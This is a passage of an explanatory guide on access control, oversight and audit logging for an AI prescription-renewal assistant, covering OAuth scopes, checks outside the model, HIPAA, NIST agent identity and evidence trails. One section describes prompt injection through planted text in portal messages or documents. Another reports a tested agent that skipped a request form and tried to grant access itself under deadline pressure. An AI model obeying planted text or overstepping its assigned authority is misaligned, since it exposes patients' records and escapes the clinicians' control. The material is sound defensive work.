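OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that gives a program limited access to an account without giving it the user's password. An authorisation server issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant presents with each request. The token carries or points to a list of permissions, called scopes, and an expiry time. For the lisinopril patient, this could work as follows.

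1. The patient signs in to the portal and asks for more tablets, or Dr Lund signs in to the EHR and opens a waiting request. The sign-in authenticates a person. It does not yet authorise the assistant to do anything.
2. The assistant proves its own identity to the authorisation server with a cryptographic key and gives the number of the renewal request.
3. The server confirms that the request is still open. It issues a token for this patient and this renewal, valid for five minutes.
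4. The assistant reads the patient's medicines, allergies, and kidney and potassium results. The server refuses anything else in the chart.
5. The assistant asks the patient about dizziness and swelling. She answers the next morning, long after the token has expired, so the assistant has to request a new one. The server checks again that the renewal is open.
6. The assistant submits a draft order. A checking program outside the language model compares it with the existing prescription and refuses it if the patient, drug or dose differs, or if the order has any status except draft.
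7. The second token expires. Dr Lund reviews the draft and signs it under her own login.

An extension called OAuth Token Exchange lets the token record both the person and the agent, so the EHR can distinguish the assistant's requests from Dr Lund's own. According to Biometric Update, the record of a signature is worthless if an agent can click its own approval button. For riskier actions, the article suggests a passkey or a biometric check, which the agent cannot supply.

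The article also covers a fault that could easily duplicate a prescription. Suppose the EHR saves the assistant's draft but its reply gets lost. The assistant tries again, and Dr Lund finds two lisinopril orders in her queue. If the order system recognises an identical retry, it can return the original draft's number instead of creating another.

Stolen tokens are much less useful if they expire quickly. If each of the 5,000 monthly requests uses two five-minute tokens, those tokens are valid for a total of 50,000 minutes. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so on average about one token is valid at any moment. A thief who copied the assistant's memory would probably get access to one or two patients' data. With a permanent key, the thief could read the whole network's charts until somebody noticed.

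An intruder who controls the assistant itself could keep asking for new tokens. The check in step 3 limits the damage because the server issues tokens only for open renewals, so the intruder could reach only the patients who have one. The network receives about 167 renewals a day.

Most tokens work for whoever holds them. Thakker suggests tying a token to the machine that requested it, or keeping it away from the agent by having a separate program, a proxy, attach it to each outgoing request. But he warns that a proxy does not reduce the agent's authority if it attaches credentials to anything the agent sends. He also warns about refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens without another sign-in, because a refresh token stored next to a five-minute access token is in effect a long-lived key.

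### What SMART on FHIR scopes can express

SMART on FHIR applies OAuth to health records. FHIR is the common standard for exchanging those records between programs. A SMART scope specifies a context, a type of record and the permitted operations. For example, `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` allows a program to read (`r`) and search (`s`) one patient's allergies. The other operations are create (`c`), update (`u`) and delete (`d`).

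| What the assistant needs | Nearest scope | What the scope still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The medication list | `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` | Use of the same list for any other purpose |
| Allergies | `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` | Use of the same list for any other purpose |
| Kidney and potassium results | `patient/Observation.rs` | Reading other results, such as a pregnancy test, unless the server supports finer filters |
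| A draft renewal | `patient/MedicationRequest.c` | Usually, a new order for any drug, at any dose, in draft or active status |

The last row matters most because the whole design depends on the assistant being able to draft but not order. A scope for creating prescriptions does not normally separate the two, so the network has to enforce that limit elsewhere.

SMART has separate scopes, beginning with `system/`, for programs that run in the background without a signed-in user. These scopes can cover every patient whom the server makes available to the program. An assistant that handles requests overnight may therefore receive a token that meets the SMART standard but gives access to the entire network's medication lists. To get the one-patient token in step 3, the network would have to put its own gateway in front of the EHR.

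The assistant may not be able to write to the record. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) reports that EHR vendors broadly standardise read access through SMART on FHIR but tightly control write access. Hospitals have to negotiate permission to place orders or create tasks, and several vendors offer it only through their own platforms, with separate certification. The renewal network should find out whether its EHR vendor allows this before buying an assistant mainly to write drafts.

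OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension allows finer permissions. A request can specify one action on one resource, such as "create one draft renewal of prescription 4471". This would suit the assistant well, but only if the EHR's authorisation server supports the extension. Someone still has to decide which renewals the assistant may draft.

### Checking each call outside the model

The network already needs a program between the model and the EHR to block opioid renewals. The same program can close most of the gaps left by scopes if it checks every call, including read-only calls. It would check that the patient matches the open request, that the assistant needs this type of data for a renewal, and that any order is an unchanged draft. If it cannot reach the list of open requests, it should refuse the call.

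Asking a clinician to approve each call would be a poor substitute. If each renewal takes six calls, 5,000 renewals a month would produce 30,000 approval requests. Repeated requests can train users to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this likely result to attacks in which a criminal sends someone login prompts until they approve one out of weariness.

An assistant can cause harm through a series of steps that are each permitted. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that ordinary authorisation software misses such sequences because it judges each request separately. Suppose a 16-year-old's chart lists a contraceptive and her mother uses the family's portal account. The assistant is allowed to read the medication list and to message the account that made the request. If it does both, it could tell the mother about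 the contraceptive. A check that tracks what the assistant has read could block free-text messages for the rest of that case. Limiting the assistant to pre-approved messages would be less flexible but easier to verify.

### How a document can mislead an agent

A language model cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from the material it is working on. For example, a specialist's letter might include the sentence "Please stop lisinopril and start losartan." Even if the specialist wrote it to a colleague eight months ago and the colleague decided against the change, the assistant may treat it as a current instruction.

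In prompt injection, someone deliberately plants text that an AI assistant may follow as instructions. The text might be in a portal message or an uploaded document, perhaps where a human reader would not see it. Security specialists call the wider problem the confused deputy, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, a patient who cannot open other people's charts could upload a document that may cause the assistant to try to open them, and the assistant might have the access to do so.

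Agents also overstep their assigned role without being attacked. Biometric Update describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant access directly.

One defence is to check for suspicious text before the model acts on it. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which monitoring agents intercepted all 162 staged attacks. The experiment included no harmless messages, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Patients phrase things in unexpected ways, and a filter that holds back a genuine report of a swollen lip could harm the patient.

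Narrow access works even if the filter fails. Suppose a planted instruction directs the assistant to collect other patients' records and send them to an outside address. Even if the model follows the instruction, the server rejects its requests for those records because the token covers only one patient. The assistant also has no tool that sends data to outside addresses.

Narrow access gives much less protection to the patient whose chart is open. Thakker says that credential controls do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. A misleading letter could still cause the assistant to omit a high potassium result from its summary, even when the drug, dose and status are all correct. The checking program should therefore fetch the potassium result directly from the laboratory system and apply the renewal rule to that number, regardless of the model's summary.

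### What the 2026 architectures tested

ClinGuard, from a team mostly based at Duke University, is the closest published design to the one the renewal network needs. An agent proposes an action, and a separate layer called the sentinel runs five checks in order: permissions and privacy, the source of each claim, the hospital's policies, completeness, and who must own and sign the action. The sentinel then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person. The agent cannot carry out actions itself. Connectors carry out each approved action with only the permissions it needs, and high-risk orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

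The team tested ClinGuard on MIMIC-IV-FHIR, a research collection of past hospital records with patients' identities removed, and on artificial patients generated by the program Synthea, but not in live care. The worked example was finding nursing-facility places for patients leaving hospital, so the tests included no medication renewals either.

To test the checks, the team made five damaged versions of each of 300 proposals, each with one fault: a missing prerequisite, an invented policy number, a skipped checkpoint that was required, reliance on an out-of-date snapshot of the record, or half-finished work reported as complete. A catch counted only if the right check fired on the damaged version and not on the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the 1,000 damaged proposals for artificial patients and 87.4% of the 500 based on MIMIC.

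Among the artificial patients, most of the shortfall came from missing prerequisites, of which ClinGuard caught 56.5% by this strict count. The original proposals already lacked required documents, so the check often fired on both the original and damaged versions. In 95% of these cases, the damage still changed the verdict from "revise" to an outright block.

The data also caused a bigger problem. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because forms and insurance records were missing, so the results do not show whether ClinGuard would let a complete and correct request through. If a renewal system blocked most good drafts as well as every bad one, staff would have to go back to handling renewals by telephone. The faults in the tests also came from ClinGuard's own rules rather than real incidents, so the tests would have missed any kind of error the designers had not thought of.

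The speed results are more encouraging, with the checks and related steps adding about a tenth of a second to each transaction. Transactions took around 25 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The test ran on one workstation with up to 32 simulated users. Duke plans a trial that will bring in hospital units at random intervals. In the trial, ClinGuard will at first draft without acting, then act only after human approval.

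Tallam's architecture is more general. One part decides whether an action is authorized, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data enforce the decision. Its most useful idea for a hospital is that authority can only shrink as one agent passes work to another. If the renewal assistant asks a second agent to interpret a laboratory report, the second agent may receive access to that report but not the right to draft. Permissions that have expired anywhere in the chain are no longer valid.

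Tallam built the core of the decision software and found that authority shrank correctly in every trial, with decisions taking a few millionths of a second. The trials tested whether the code follows its own rules, but did not connect it to a working agent under attack, which Tallam leaves as a next step. Tallam argues for the system's guarantees but does not formally prove them, including for the healthcare workflow the paper describes.

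For the renewal network, the two papers are good evidence that checks of this kind take little time. Neither measures how many harmful renewals the checks would prevent.

### What HIPAA requires

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the American law that protects health information, requires hospitals to assign each user a unique name or number for identifying and tracking them. It defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access and does not mention AI agents. Whether the assistant is a "user" is arguable, but letting it share Dr Lund's login would defeat the purpose of the requirement either way, because the login would no longer show which actions were hers. The rule also requires hospitals to verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be.

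Under the minimum necessary standard in HIPAA's Privacy Rule, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires. The standard exempts disclosures to health care providers for treatment, and requests by them, but not a hospital's internal use, although clinicians sometimes believe that all treatment is exempt. The exemption probably does not cover sending a whole chart to a software vendor, because the vendor is not providing treatment.

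An AI renewing a lisinopril prescription probably does not need a psychiatrist's notes from 2019. HIPAA gives hospitals discretion over how they limit access, and it does not require tokens that expire after five minutes or permissions restricted to one patient. Those are engineering choices that make it easier for a hospital to show that it took reasonable care.

A proposed revision of the Security Rule has stalled. It would require stronger protections, including multi-factor authentication, encryption and better tracking of equipment and software, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the health department moved the projected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The government now classes the rule as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final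 action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, says agencies use this label when they expect no regulatory action within twelve months.

The rule may never be finalised as proposed. A coalition of more than 100 health care organisations asked the health secretary to withdraw it in December 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports. The government estimated its first-year cost at about $9 billion, according to Paubox's *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates*. The existing rule remains in force, and regulators continue to bring cases under it. The health department also planned to finalise changes to the Privacy Rule in 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda*, so the network's lawyers should check the current text of both rules.

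### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to work out how existing identity standards apply to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments. The renewal network faces several of their questions, such as how to hand authority to an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone. They also asked how to set least privilege (access to only what the present task needs) when an agent's actions are hard to predict. This is easier for a renewal assistant than for a general-purpose agent, because the assistant's designers can list the data it needs in advance.

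Businesses largely agree that AI agents should have their own identities and limited access. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a related NIST request, in which companies including Okta and Cloudflare supported unique credentials, limited authorisation and very fast revocation for agents. Some of these companies sell identity and security products, so they have a commercial interest in these measures. Respondents also saw NIST's current digital identity guidelines as a foundation, but an incomplete one for agents.

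*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

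A hospital can use the tenets as a checklist when questioning a vendor, but it cannot yet buy a product that NIST has shown to satisfy them. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory. In November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as seeking comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.) The use cases in the February paper are office work, security and software development, so a hospital would still have to adapt the guide to patient records.

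### Emergencies, job changes and revocation

Hospitals usually let clinicians override access limits in an emergency, which is called "breaking the glass". The clinician gives a reason and someone reviews it later. HIPAA requires a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency, but the renewal assistant doesn't need to use it. If a patient reports a swollen lip, the clinician who takes over the case can break the glass herself if necessary. Emergency access makes borrowed logins especially dangerous, because an assistant with Dr Lund's login may also have her emergency access.

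The authorisation server can also fail. When it does, the assistant should stop, and clinicians should renew prescriptions under their own logins. Keeping a backup credential with unrestricted access for emergencies would undo the other limits, and staff would probably use it the first time they were busy.

When people change jobs, their access often isn't updated. Suppose Dr Lund moves from primary care to a research post in March. If the network recorded her authority when it set up the assistant, overnight drafts may still go to her in June. The authorisation server should look up her current role each time it issues a token that depends on her authority. Booth and colleagues are considering the SCIM standard, which automates the creation, updating and removal of identities across systems. The network also needs to reassign her waiting drafts, or patients may run out of tablets while their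 renewals sit in a queue nobody checks.

Revocation takes several steps, because disabling the assistant's identity stops new tokens but may not cancel those already issued. Many servers accept a token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. The assistant could therefore keep its access for up to five minutes with a five-minute token, or for a whole shift with an eight-hour one. The checking program can close this gap by immediately refusing all the assistant's calls. Staff also need to cancel refresh tokens and any keys that the vendor holds. They should rehearse these steps on a test system, because the easiest way to find a forgotten pilot key is to see whether the assistant still works after shutdown.

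### Subcontractors and agents built into the EHR

The assistant's vendor may send patient text to a language-model supplier and store files with a cloud company. Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital is a business associate and must sign an agreement to protect the data. Subcontractors that handle the data must accept the same restrictions, but they sign with the vendor, and the hospital may never see those agreements. The network should ask for a list of every company that receives patient data and why each one needs it.

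Technical limits help here, along with contracts. The model supplier needs the text of the lisinopril case to produce a draft, but not the token that opens the chart. If the network or its vendor keeps the token in separate software, a breach at the supplier exposes the text already sent but doesn't let the intruder fetch more. Vendor support staff should have named accounts that expire, because a shared "vendor support" login brings back the problems of the shared service account.

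Agents inside the EHR are harder to control. The EHR company runs the software, stores the records and writes the log, so the network may have nowhere to put its own checking program. The network may only be able to choose which features to switch on and for which staff. Hospitals that rely on their EHR company's AI tools will often be in this position.

The network can still test such an agent on an invented patient before using it for real ones:

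- Ask the agent for a summary, then check whether the log distinguishes its chart readings from the user's.
- Remove the user's access to one part of the chart and see whether the agent loses it too.
- Place a harmless stray instruction in a test document and see whether the agent follows it.
- Switch the agent off and time how long it keeps responding.

If the log shows only the clinician's name, the built-in agent is effectively using the clinician's login, however well the vendor has secured it internally. The network might accept this for a chart summary, which a clinician can check against the chart. It should be much more reluctant to let the agent draft prescriptions, and it can leave that feature off until the vendor provides a separate identity for the agent and a way to restrict what it writes.

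## Recording what the AI did and why it was allowed

Once the assistant has its own identity, the network can identify it, rather than Dr Lund, as the user that opened the lisinopril patient's chart. An investigator also needs to know what the chart contained that day, how the assistant interpreted it and which approved rule allowed the draft to proceed. Hospitals keep those facts in separate places, often under different managers.

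### Four records of the same renewal

| Record | What it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EHR access log | Who or what opened or changed which part of the chart, and when | What the assistant did with the information |
| Technical trace | The assistant's steps: its instructions, the text and results it received, its calls to other software, its output | Whether anyone had approved that behaviour |
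| Clinical record | Test results, messages and the signed prescription | What the draft looked like before signing, and any drafts that nobody signed |
| Governance file | The approval, test results, known hazards, and the dates when each version was in use | Anything about an individual patient |

A privacy officer who suspects a clerk of reading a neighbour's chart may need only the access log. Engineers usually own the trace, which they use to fix faults and may delete after a month. According to *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026), each department in many hospitals negotiates its own logging arrangements. A second AI tool may therefore record its activity in a completely different way.

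An evidence trail links these records through shared identifiers, so that an outsider can reconstruct a case and the approvals behind it. In the renewal network, the request number appears on every step of the trace, every chart reading and the order. The trace also includes the assistant's release number, which the outsider can use to find the governance file.

Without a request number, an investigator has to match records by patient and time. That fails if the patient asked for lisinopril and a diabetes drug in the same message, or if two systems' clocks show different times. The release number is easier to forget, and nothing can replace it, because the governance file doesn't contain patient names and an investigator can't find the right page by searching for a patient.

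### A log entry for one renewal

| Field | Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | R-58213 | Links all four records |
| Actor | Renewal assistant, release 4.2 | Separates its actions from Dr Lund's |
| Person represented | Dr Lund, under the standing rule for overnight drafts | Shows whose authority the draft relied on |
| Patient | The patient's record number | Shows whether the assistant stayed in one chart |
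| Purpose | Renewal of prescription 4471 | Shows whether each chart reading was necessary |
| Time | Request 2 March, 18:40; draft 3 March, 07:53; signature 12:10 | Puts events in order |
| Model and prompt version | The supplier's exact model version; prompt 31 | Identifies other patients whom the same version handled |
| Data retrieved | Medication list, version 12; allergy list, version 3; potassium 4.7 and kidney test, both from 11 November; the patient's reply, word for word | Shows what the assistant had to work with |
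| Output | Draft for lisinopril 20 mg, 90 tablets; summary stating "no changes by other doctors" | Preserves the draft as it was before anyone edited it |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule set 14, with the result of each check | Shows why the software let the draft through |
| Reviewer's edits | None; Dr Lund saw the summary and did not open the full reply | Separates what she saw from what she could have seen |
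| Final action | Dr Lund signed 19 seconds after opening the draft; the order went to the pharmacy | Shows what reached the patient |
| Later outcome | Emergency visit on 14 April, potassium 6.7; linked in November | Connects the renewal to possible harm |

The last field stayed empty for months because nobody connected the emergency visit with the renewal until the family complained. A hospital can search automatically for emergency visits soon after a renewal, but the timing does not prove that the renewal caused the visit.

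### Answering a complaint eight months later

In November the patient's daughter writes to the network. She has seen her mother's chart, which lists spironolactone, a diuretic, from 20 February. Spironolactone can raise potassium to a dangerous level in someone who also takes lisinopril. She asks why a computer renewed the lisinopril when the chart showed the other drug. She also suspects that nobody had looked at a recent blood test.

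The investigator starts from the prescription and finds request R-58213.

1. The governance file shows that rule set 14 was in force on 3 March and required potassium and kidney tests from the past twelve months. The tests were less than four months old and normal, so the suspicion about the blood test is wrong.
2. The assistant read version 12 of the medication list, which did not include spironolactone. An outside heart specialist had prescribed it, and his letter arrived on 5 March. Staff added the drug on 9 March and entered the date on which the patient had started taking it. The chart therefore now shows a drug that neither the assistant nor Dr Lund could have found in the list.
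3. The patient's own reply contained a warning. She wrote that her dose was the same, that she had no dizziness or swelling, and that "the heart doctor put me on a water tablet". The assistant summarised this as no changes by other doctors.
4. The checking program had fetched the potassium result directly from the laboratory, but it took the answer about other doctors from the assistant's summary. The rule for passing the case to a clinician never fired.
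5. The governance file lists the replies that testers tried before release. All those that mentioned a new medicine gave its name. None described it the way this patient did.
6. Dr Lund saw the summary. The full reply was one click away.

The network should now tell the daughter that her mother did report the new drug, that the assistant lost that information, and that the network had approved a check that depended on the assistant's reading. The investigator can also search for other replies that the same model version may have misread.

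If the log had not recorded the data the assistant retrieved, the investigator would have only today's medication list and the assistant's summary. From the list, she would wrongly conclude that the assistant had ignored a drug listed there. If she discovered the later edit, she would probably conclude from the summary that the patient had forgotten to mention the tablet, and the network would wrongly blame the patient for her own injury.

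Other missing entries would be less serious in this case. If the record lacked the model version, for example, the network could still answer the daughter, but it could not tell which other patients to check.

### What AuditEvent and Provenance leave out

FHIR, which is published by the organisation HL7, has two standard formats for parts of this trail. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* describes the first. An AuditEvent records who took part in an event, which data they used, when and where it happened, and under what authority. Every program involved should write its own entry, so when the assistant reads the potassium result, its software and the EHR would normally each write one. This duplication is deliberate, because if the EHR recorded a reading and the assistant's software recorded nothing, someone may have bypassed the checking program.

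HL7's *Resource Provenance* covers how a piece of data came to exist in its current form. One Provenance could record that the assistant created the draft on behalf of Dr Lund, using a particular test result and medication list. A second could record her signature. Under HL7's guidance on managing record entries, every entry comes with an AuditEvent, and new or changed content also comes with a Provenance.

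| | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Reading, searching, changing, signing in, refusals of access | Creating, changing, deleting or signing data |
| Misses | The content of the assistant's output, and the reviewer's edits | Readings that led to no new data, and refused requests |
| Who writes it | Every program involved, ideally | The program that made the change |

A vendor's logs can meet the FHIR standard and still give an investigator very little information. In the current published version, a valid AuditEvent needs only a code for the kind of event, the time it was recorded, at least one participant and the source of the entry. The fields for the patient and the data are optional, so a hospital buying FHIR-compliant logging should state which optional fields it wants.

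Versioning is another weak point. Provenance should refer to a specific version when data can change, but HL7 does not require every system to keep versions. If the EHR overwrites the medication list with each update, a reviewer who follows a reference to version 12 will not find that version.

Neither format has dedicated fields for a language model's version or prompt. HL7's trial-use guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, partly fills that gap. It requires a label on any data that AI has produced or altered, and an optional Provenance resource can record the model, the prompt, the data supplied and the person who checked the result. The label alone does not show whether Dr Lund examined a prescription closely or signed it unread. HL7 also explains that the guide relies on the producing system to declare that it used AI and includes no method of detecting undeclared use.

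### MedLog, a proposed common log

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a format designed for AI from the start. They call it MedLog and model it on syslog, a common format in which computers record events. Each time a program calls an AI model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields:

- a header with times and identifiers
- the model and its version
- the user, which may be a person or another program
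- the target, usually a patient
- the inputs
- internal artifacts, such as retrieved documents or the model's reasoning text
- the outputs that people see
- outcomes
- user feedback

The software sends the first message as soon as the model starts, so a crash still leaves a record. Later messages add the output and, perhaps weeks afterwards, the outcome. Zitnik Lab's draft *MedLog API Specification* gives each event its own identifier and allows an optional second one shared by every event in a run. The network should require the shared identifier for any agent that takes several steps per renewal.

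The researchers tried MedLog in four hospital settings.

| Place | What the AI did | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extracted data for reports on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

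These trials are good evidence that one format can serve very different systems, from one on a laptop at a Vietnamese hospital to a scheduling system with millions of predictions. They are weaker evidence that the format would serve the renewal network's purpose, because none of the four systems drafted orders and the researchers used the logs to study patterns across many cases rather than to settle a dispute about a single case.

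MedLog also has no separate field for the purpose of a request or for a checking program's decision, which together explain why the network allowed the draft. A hospital could put them in the header or among the artifacts, but another hospital would probably put them somewhere else, and their records would no longer share a common format.

### Why a model's written reasons are weak evidence

Suppose the trace also contains the assistant's explanation: "Potassium is normal and the patient reports no changes, so this request meets the renewal rules." A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates the draft, and nothing forces the explanation to match the computation behind the decision, so reviewers can't rely on it to learn why the assistant decided as it did. The assistant could have written the same sentence whether it misunderstood "water tablet" or ignored the second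 half of the reply.

Text that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, so the reasoning is worth keeping as a source of explanations to test. An investigator could replace "water tablet" with "spironolactone" in the same reply, run it many times, and see whether the summary changes. If it does, the vague wording was probably the cause, even if the explanation gives a different reason.

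The Bern trial shows how a model can depend on something its users would not guess. The trial's model, BEACON, estimates the risk of organ failure from bedside measurements and laboratory results; it is not a language model. Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours and compared their risk scores with the age of the last lactate test. As the age rose from under two hours to over 22, the average score fell from 0.18 to 0.01, although these patients were getting worse. The model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign that a doctor was worried. A clinician could easily have mistaken the falling score for a sign of improvement. The researchers found the pattern only by comparing thousands of logged inputs with the scores that followed.

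Rerunning the model does not settle the matter either, because language models usually choose among likely words partly at random, the supplier may have withdrawn the March version, and the chart has changed since then. The San Diego hospital asked its language model the same question about the same patient several times to take the majority answer. On average, two answers agreed 95.4% of the time. Agreement was almost perfect on documented facts such as pregnancy status, but only 86.4% on whether the notes described an infection.

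If the renewal assistant varied as much as the San Diego average, a second run would give a different answer on about 230 of the month's 5,000 requests. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the San Diego average comes from a different task, extracting facts for a quality report. A correct answer on a rerun in November cannot prove that the assistant read the reply correctly in March. The checking program is easier to examine because it is ordinary software and should return the same decision every time from the recorded inputs and rule set 14.

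### Protecting the log from changes

After a serious injury, several people may have reason to want the log changed. The first protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. According to HL7, servers that hold AuditEvents would generally reject updates and deletions too.

Whoever administers the storage can often get around its limits, so neither the vendor nor the people who build and run the assistant should have any power over its log. In the renewal network, the security team runs the log and cannot change the assistant. Its developers can read the traces they need but cannot edit them.

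A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change produces a different one. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. A simplified chain could multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new entry and keep the last two digits.

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | After someone changes 58 to 48 |
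|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Potassium 5.8 | 58 | 58 | 48 |
| 2. Draft for 20 mg | 20 | 7 × 58 + 20 = 426, so 26 | 7 × 48 + 20 = 356, so 56 |
| 3. Signed for 90 tablets | 90 | 7 × 26 + 90 = 272, so 72 | 7 × 56 + 90 = 482, so 82 |

Changing the potassium value in the first entry changes all three fingerprints. A forger who leaves the old fingerprints in place is easily caught, because they no longer match the entries. But if he recalculates all three, the change can be detected only if somebody else has kept the original final fingerprint, 72. The network should therefore send the latest fingerprint to a separate organisation or system at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. Under this toy rule, anyone could find another set of entries that ends in 72, but real hash functions, such as SHA-256, make that practically impossible.

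A hash chain protects entries only after the network has stored them. Even then, someone could delete the newest entries undetected if no outside copy of their fingerprints exists yet. The chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, so if the assistant records the wrong potassium value, the chain preserves the error. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged or show that Dr Lund herself was at the keyboard.

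Inaccurate clocks can make a log misleading even when nobody has been dishonest. If the EHR's clock runs five hours slow, the log shows Dr Lund signing the lisinopril draft before the assistant wrote it. An error of a few seconds can be enough to put automated steps in the wrong order. All the systems should take their time from a common source and raise an alert when their clocks drift apart. An AuditEvent can hold both the time an event happened and the time it was recorded, which helps when a network fault delays the entry.

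### What the law requires

American law requires less than the log entry above contains. HIPAA's Security Rule, as published on govinfo, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient information, but it does not list the events or fields to record. A hospital that collects logs and never looks at them does only half of what the rule requires.

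Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), hospitals must keep any documentation required by the Security Rule for six years after it was created or last in effect, whichever is later. If the network adopts an access policy for the assistant in January 2026 and replaces it in June 2027, it must keep the old policy until June 2033. The regulation does not mention raw audit logs, and it is arguable whether they count as required documentation. The network's lawyers may well advise keeping the logs for six years too. State laws on medical records may require longer.

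The EU AI Act sets more specific duties for high-risk systems, a class that includes many clinical ones, as Dhar and colleagues note. Article 12 requires that such a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, which here would be the hospital. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties apply only once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect.

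| | HIPAA | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Good practice for renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Activity in systems with electronic patient information | Events relevant to risks, changes and monitoring | Every field in the log entry above |
| How long to keep it | Six years for required documentation; no stated period for raw logs | A suitable period, at least six months | Until the deadline for a legal claim has passed, or as long as the clinical record if that is longer |

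The daughter complained after eight months. A European hospital that deleted its logs after six would have had none to show her. It might also have broken the law, since six months is hard to defend as a suitable retention period for prescriptions whose harm can take that long to be discovered.

### Objections to keeping so much

**The log is a store of private information.** The trace contains the patient's messages, her test results and perhaps things she would tell nobody else. In the working draft of FHIR's next version, HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* describes even the plain access record as very sensitive and calls for tight control over who sees it. Noori and colleagues suggest that the log store references to EHR data instead of copies. That works well for a laboratory result, provided the EHR keeps old versions, but somebody still has to keep the exact words of the patient's reply.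 The network can restrict the full trace to a few named investigators and log every time one of them opens it.

**Staff time costs more than storage.** Staff have to connect the systems and read what they produce. Storing text is rarely a problem. If one renewal's trace takes up 100 kilobytes, roughly 16,000 words, six years of requests would take up about 36 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Images, or a model that runs every five minutes, as in Bern, need far more space.

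Noori and colleagues suggest saving money by keeping detailed traces for only a sample of cases, or only after some sign of risk. Sampling is fine for spotting trends, but a network that kept one trace in ten would probably have no trace of the lisinopril case. A risk trigger would probably have missed it too, because nothing about it looked risky at the time. The network should keep a detailed trace of every case that ends in a prescription.

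Lawyers may use the log against the hospital. In this case it would damage the hospital's defence, because it shows that the patient gave a warning and the assistant lost it. A hospital's lawyer might reasonably prefer that nobody could prove that. But without the log, the patient would still have her injury and her own account of what she wrote, and the hospital could not rebut the claim that Dr Lund ignored a drug on the list. Some hospitals will lose cases because they kept good logs. The reason to keep them anyway is that the network can protect the next patient who writes "water tablet" only if it knows what went wrong. The network should set the deletion date in advance and suspend deletion as soon as it expects a claim.

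**Managers will use the log to watch staff.** The log records that Dr Lund signed after 19 seconds, and a manager could easily rank every prescriber by speed. But a fast signature isn't necessarily careless, since she may have known the patient for years. In the Vietnamese trial, the software classed each alert as "handled" or "ignored", and clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about patients with the most severe tetanus. Noori and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including alert fatigue and that the patient's decline was already obvious. A manager who treated every ignored alert as carelessness might have punished clinicians who already knew the patient was getting worse.

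The network could agree with staff representatives that managers see review times only for whole clinics, and that investigators may open a named clinician's record only for a specific complaint or safety concern. It should write these limits into the log's access rules, because a promise in a staff newsletter would not stop a manager from using individual records to measure performance.

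## Making human review catch errors

Dr Lund signed the lisinopril draft 19 seconds after opening it, without reading the patient's full reply. The network had placed renewals at the draft level because it assumed a prescriber would notice a mistake before it reached the pharmacy. The recommend level depends on the same assumption. According to an article in BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. The article calls the assumption behind this advice fragile because clinicians are already working at the limits of their time and attention.

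### How often doctors miss an AI's mistakes

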